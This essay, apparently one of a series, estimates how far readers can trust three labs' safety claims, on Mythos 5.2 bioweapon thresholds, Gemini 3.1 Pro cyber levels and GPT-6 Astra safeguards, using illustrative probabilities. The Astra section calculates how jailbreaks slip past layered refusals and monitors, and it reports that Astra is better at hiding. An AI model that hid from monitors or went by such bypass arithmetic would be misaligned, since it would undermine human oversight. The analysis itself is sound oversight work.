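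The priors, miss rates (m) and misreport rates (r) below are illustrative, as are the estimates calculated from them. As before, m and r combine into q, the chance that the developer would publish the sentence even if it were false. All three results depend heavily on the prior, and a reader who starts twice as worried will usually end up about twice as worried. Each reading therefore identifies the assumption that matters most after the prior.

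### Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past it. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons. As Anthropic defined it in September's card for Mythos 5.1, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, and in November it decided the same about Mythos 5.2.

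The verdict is about what the model can do, so it also applies to Fable. If it is wrong, Fable's main remaining protection is its safeguards, which change over time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) provides some real-world evidence of the danger, reporting that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons.

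In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main biology results from the new card. Each team worked with the model on one of two scenarios, and graders scored the teams' reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. The model evidently saved people a lot of time, although their plans still would not have worked.

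Anthropic has to rely on graders because its automated tests no longer provide much reassurance. Mythos 5.1 had already passed the company's benchmarks on both automated tests for CB-2. On the test that involves designing RNA sequences, Anthropic judged that the model matched the top performers in the American labour market, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction part beat the best of 57 people. The company says that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be past CB-2.

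Human ratings are noisy, though. In September's expert testing, two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0 for usefulness. The biologists' median was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.

The verdict has not changed since the previous card, but a reader comparing it with older cards should first check whether the definition has changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A changed word can also be a correction. In June, Anthropic changed the stated alignment risk in the summary of the Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card.

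Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. He doesn't always side with Anthropic, and in the same post he rejects its verdict on automated AI research. But he read the card without testing the model, so he can vouch only for the company's reasoning, not its data. He describes such marginal decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually turn out well.

He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden change, which seems right. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 fell short because of weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration. Better prompts and tools partly fixed these faults, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. If somebody found a way around those gaps, the same model could become much more useful after its card was published. A slow rise in scores between cards would give little warning of that.

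#### An estimate for Mythos 5.2

Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the model is past CB-2 at 10%. The model has probably passed the lower threshold and its automated scores are very high, but its immediate predecessor showed only modest gains.

A range of 25% to 60% seems reasonable for m. A model that could replace a top specialist ought to have impressed at least one grader, which argues for the lower end. Limits in the testing argue for the higher end. The teams had 16 hours, whereas a well-resourced group would have months, and some teams had trouble with the product and its tools. In September, many of the expert tests used an earlier copy without refusal training, and Anthropic suspected that this copy's weaknesses were more pronounced. The RNA test allowed one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost at most $40 at the new model's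 standard price, and a serious attacker could afford far more.

The range for r is 5% to 20%. Anthropic publishes many unflattering results, and it had already expanded its biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1 without a CB-2 rating, so admitting that a model was past CB-2 might hurt it less than it would another company. But METR found that Anthropic's public wording on AI research was more confident than its private wording. Mowshowitz also asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without a stated number, executives have a lot of room to choose the convenient answer.

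If Anthropic would publish the sentence for 95% of models that really are below the threshold, the reader should end up with a probability between 3.3% and 7.4% that the model is above it. The miss rate, m, affects this result more than r does. Raising m from 25% to 60%, with r at 5%, increases the probability from 3.3% to 6.8%, while raising r from 5% to 20%, with m at 25%, increases it only to 4.5%.

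California's penalty would do little about that, because it is small and exempts most honest mistakes, though shareholders might claim more.

The most useful addition Anthropic could make is the feasibility score that the same graders would give a plan by a world-leading specialist working without the model. If the specialist scored 8, a top score of 3 would be good evidence that the model cannot replace one. The reader might then cut m to 10% and, with r at 10%, reach an estimate of 2.2%. If the specialist also scored 3, the test could hardly detect the ability. With m at 90%, the reader's estimate would be 9.6%, close to the starting estimate.

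### Google DeepMind on an early warning in cybersecurity

ConductAtlas, a site that archives and analyses such documents, quotes Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the card, in cybersecurity "the model has reached the alert threshold", as Gemini 3 Pro had, but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL". Uplift here means extra help to an attacker.

The verdict does not cover newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a separate card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Readers often have to consult more than one card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card says the company has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety" and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a more complete safety report "once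 per model family". One critic responded that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

The sentence is a claim about capability. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined critical levels by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", so even good safeguards cannot make the denial true. The company still deploys mitigations in cybersecurity, which suggests that it does not want to rely on the denial alone. Later verdicts may use a different scale, since version 3.1 adds "Tracked Capability Levels" to the critical ones.

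The denial for Gemini 3 Pro was based partly on its failure to solve any of 13 newer, harder challenges. If those were a random sample, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 21%. The verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers to its predecessor, so the second alert is not fresh evidence for a reader who has already taken the first into account.

The outside checks on Gemini 3 are hard to judge because Google did not name the testers. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review of the model's documents pointed out that named testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer.

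#### An estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro

The reader has to assess the alert and the denial separately here. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% probability that the model is past the critical level, and that 95% of models past that level and 30% of models below it would set off the alert. The alert alone raises the probability to 44%.

The denial then lowers the reader's estimate. The harder follow-up tests could easily miss a dangerous model, so m might be 30% to 60%. r might be 10% to 30%, because the decision rests on the company's own judgement and nobody outside can question the testers. Google DeepMind did disclose the alert, which is a reason not to set r higher. If the company would deny that the critical level had been reached for 90% of the harmless models that set off an alert, the reader's estimate ends up between 25% and 39%.

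The alert raises a reader's estimate more than the denial lowers it, so someone who started at 20% should finish more worried, even though the sentence ends with a denial.

Under the same assumptions, the company's phrase for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", would have led the reader to an estimate between 69% and 83%. OpenAI used similar words about Astra 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. One case proves little, but it is a reason to treat "cannot rule out" as a serious warning even when it sounds like routine caution.

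The result for Gemini depends most on how often harmless models set off the alert. If 60% of them do, the reader's final estimate is between 14% and 24%, and if 10% do, it is between 49% and 66%. Changing m or r within the chosen ranges makes much less difference.

Google DeepMind could narrow this down by publishing how far below the critical level it set the alert threshold, along with the scores of several older and weaker models on the same tests. If models that nobody considers dangerous also reached the alert threshold, readers could mostly ignore the alert.

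A false denial could be expensive in Europe. ConductAtlas considers the disclosed alert relevant to the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the EU AI Office enforces. But "levels of uplift required" is vague, so a regulator would have to decide what level was required before it could show that the model had reached it.

### OpenAI on safeguards for Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It had already declared the model Critical, so it was no longer disputing what Astra could do. The assurance covers GPT-6 Astra as released two days later, with the protections in place at the time. The later GPT-6.2 Astra needs its own evidence.

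OpenAI had used almost the same words in July about GPT-5.6, which it rated only High. The danger was greater by September, so the company was making a bigger claim with the same word, "sufficiently," and needed better evidence for it.

OpenAI's summary described its protections against harmful cyber actions as "significantly strengthened", and the safeguards did change. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) among the new restrictions. Encryption makes the model harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a customer from getting the public version to help with an attack.

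OpenAI relies on refusals, monitors and access limits to stop that customer. In one set of jailbreak tests, 8.5% of requests got past Astra's refusals. If, for illustration, the monitors stop 99% of those, about one request in 1,200 gets through both, and someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success. If wording that gets past the refusals also tends to get past the monitors, the monitors might stop only 80%. Someone who makes 100 attempts would then have an 82% chance of at least one success.

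This arithmetic is too pessimistic in two ways. OpenAI can ban an account long before its thousandth attempt, and an attacker would need a whole series of useful answers to build a working attack on a hardened system, which gives the monitors more chances to notice. So how quickly the company notices an attacker matters at least as much as the share of requests it blocks.

Monitoring may have become harder at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI admits Astra is better at hiding. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, but paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. That is enough time to catch an obvious fault, but probably not to find out what determined attackers can do.

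Irregular's outside tests measured what Astra could do, but not whether an attacker can get that help through the public product, so they do not settle the question.

#### An estimate for Astra's safeguards

The claim needs a precise definition before anyone can assign it a probability. Here, "the safeguards fail" means that within a year somebody either steals the model or finds a repeatable way through all the layers to get its help with a Critical-level attack. Suppose the prior is 30%, because attackers have a year to look and much to gain.

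The range for m is wide, at 40% to 80%. The figures are high because testers can try only the attacks they think of, and attackers keep trying long after testing ends. OpenAI's failure to act on early signs before the Hugging Face break-in is another reason for a high figure. Its large programme of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 is a reason not to assume the worst, if it put similar effort into Astra.

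The estimate of 10% to 30% for r reflects strong commercial pressure to release and a framework that lets the company judge what is "sufficient". OpenAI's strict reading of its own Critical definition is some reason to believe this estimate.

If OpenAI would publish the sentence for 95% of safeguards that would hold, the reader's estimate ends up between 17% and 28%. At 28%, the sentence has barely changed the estimate. With r at 10%, increasing m from 40% to 80% raises the estimate from 17% to 27%, but with m at 40%, increasing r from 10% to 30% raises it only to 21%. The sentence would therefore not be a strong assurance even to a reader who was certain the company was honest.

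A false statement might be hard to punish because OpenAI could defend "sufficiently" as an opinion, but the FTC's demand for documents makes a deliberate falsehood riskier. A major cyberattack is also more likely to become public than a quiet failure in biology, so OpenAI has more reason to worry about its reputation here.

OpenAI would help readers most by publishing the results of an outside attack on the complete public system, including how long the attackers had and how many of their attempts got past every layer. If a skilled team found no repeatable way through in a month, a reader might lower m to 20% and, with r at 10%, arrive at 11%. If the team did find a repeatable way through, OpenAI would have to fix it before anyone could call the safeguards sufficient.

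### The three readings compared

The percentages in the table describe three different dangers, so a lower figure does not make one company more trustworthy than another.

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Threshold for novel weapons not reached | Critical cyber level not ruled out by the first tests, then ruled out by judgement | Safeguards sufficient for a model rated Critical in cybersecurity |
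| Main evidence | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Alert reached; Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 older challenges and 0 of 13 newer ones | 91.5% of requests refused in one set of jailbreak tests, with further layers behind |
| Change from the previous card | Same verdict, with higher scores | Same verdict as for Gemini 3 Pro | Rating up from High to Critical, but still "sufficiently" |
| Outside check | Mowshowitz agreed, based on published results | Google did not name its testers for Gemini 3 | Irregular tested the model's abilities |
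| Cost of a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation in California; possible shareholder claims | EU fine of up to 3% of revenue | California penalty, FTC action, public embarrassment |
| Prior (illustrative) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Miss rate, m (illustrative) | 25–60% | 30–60% | 40–80% |
| Misreport rate, r (illustrative) | 5–20% | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| Estimate after reading (illustrative) | 3–7% | 25–39% | 17–28% |
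| What matters most after the prior | Miss rate | How often harmless models set off the alert | Miss rate |
| Most useful disclosure | A top specialist's score from the same graders | Distance from the alert to the critical level, with older models' scores | Results of an outside attack on the complete system |
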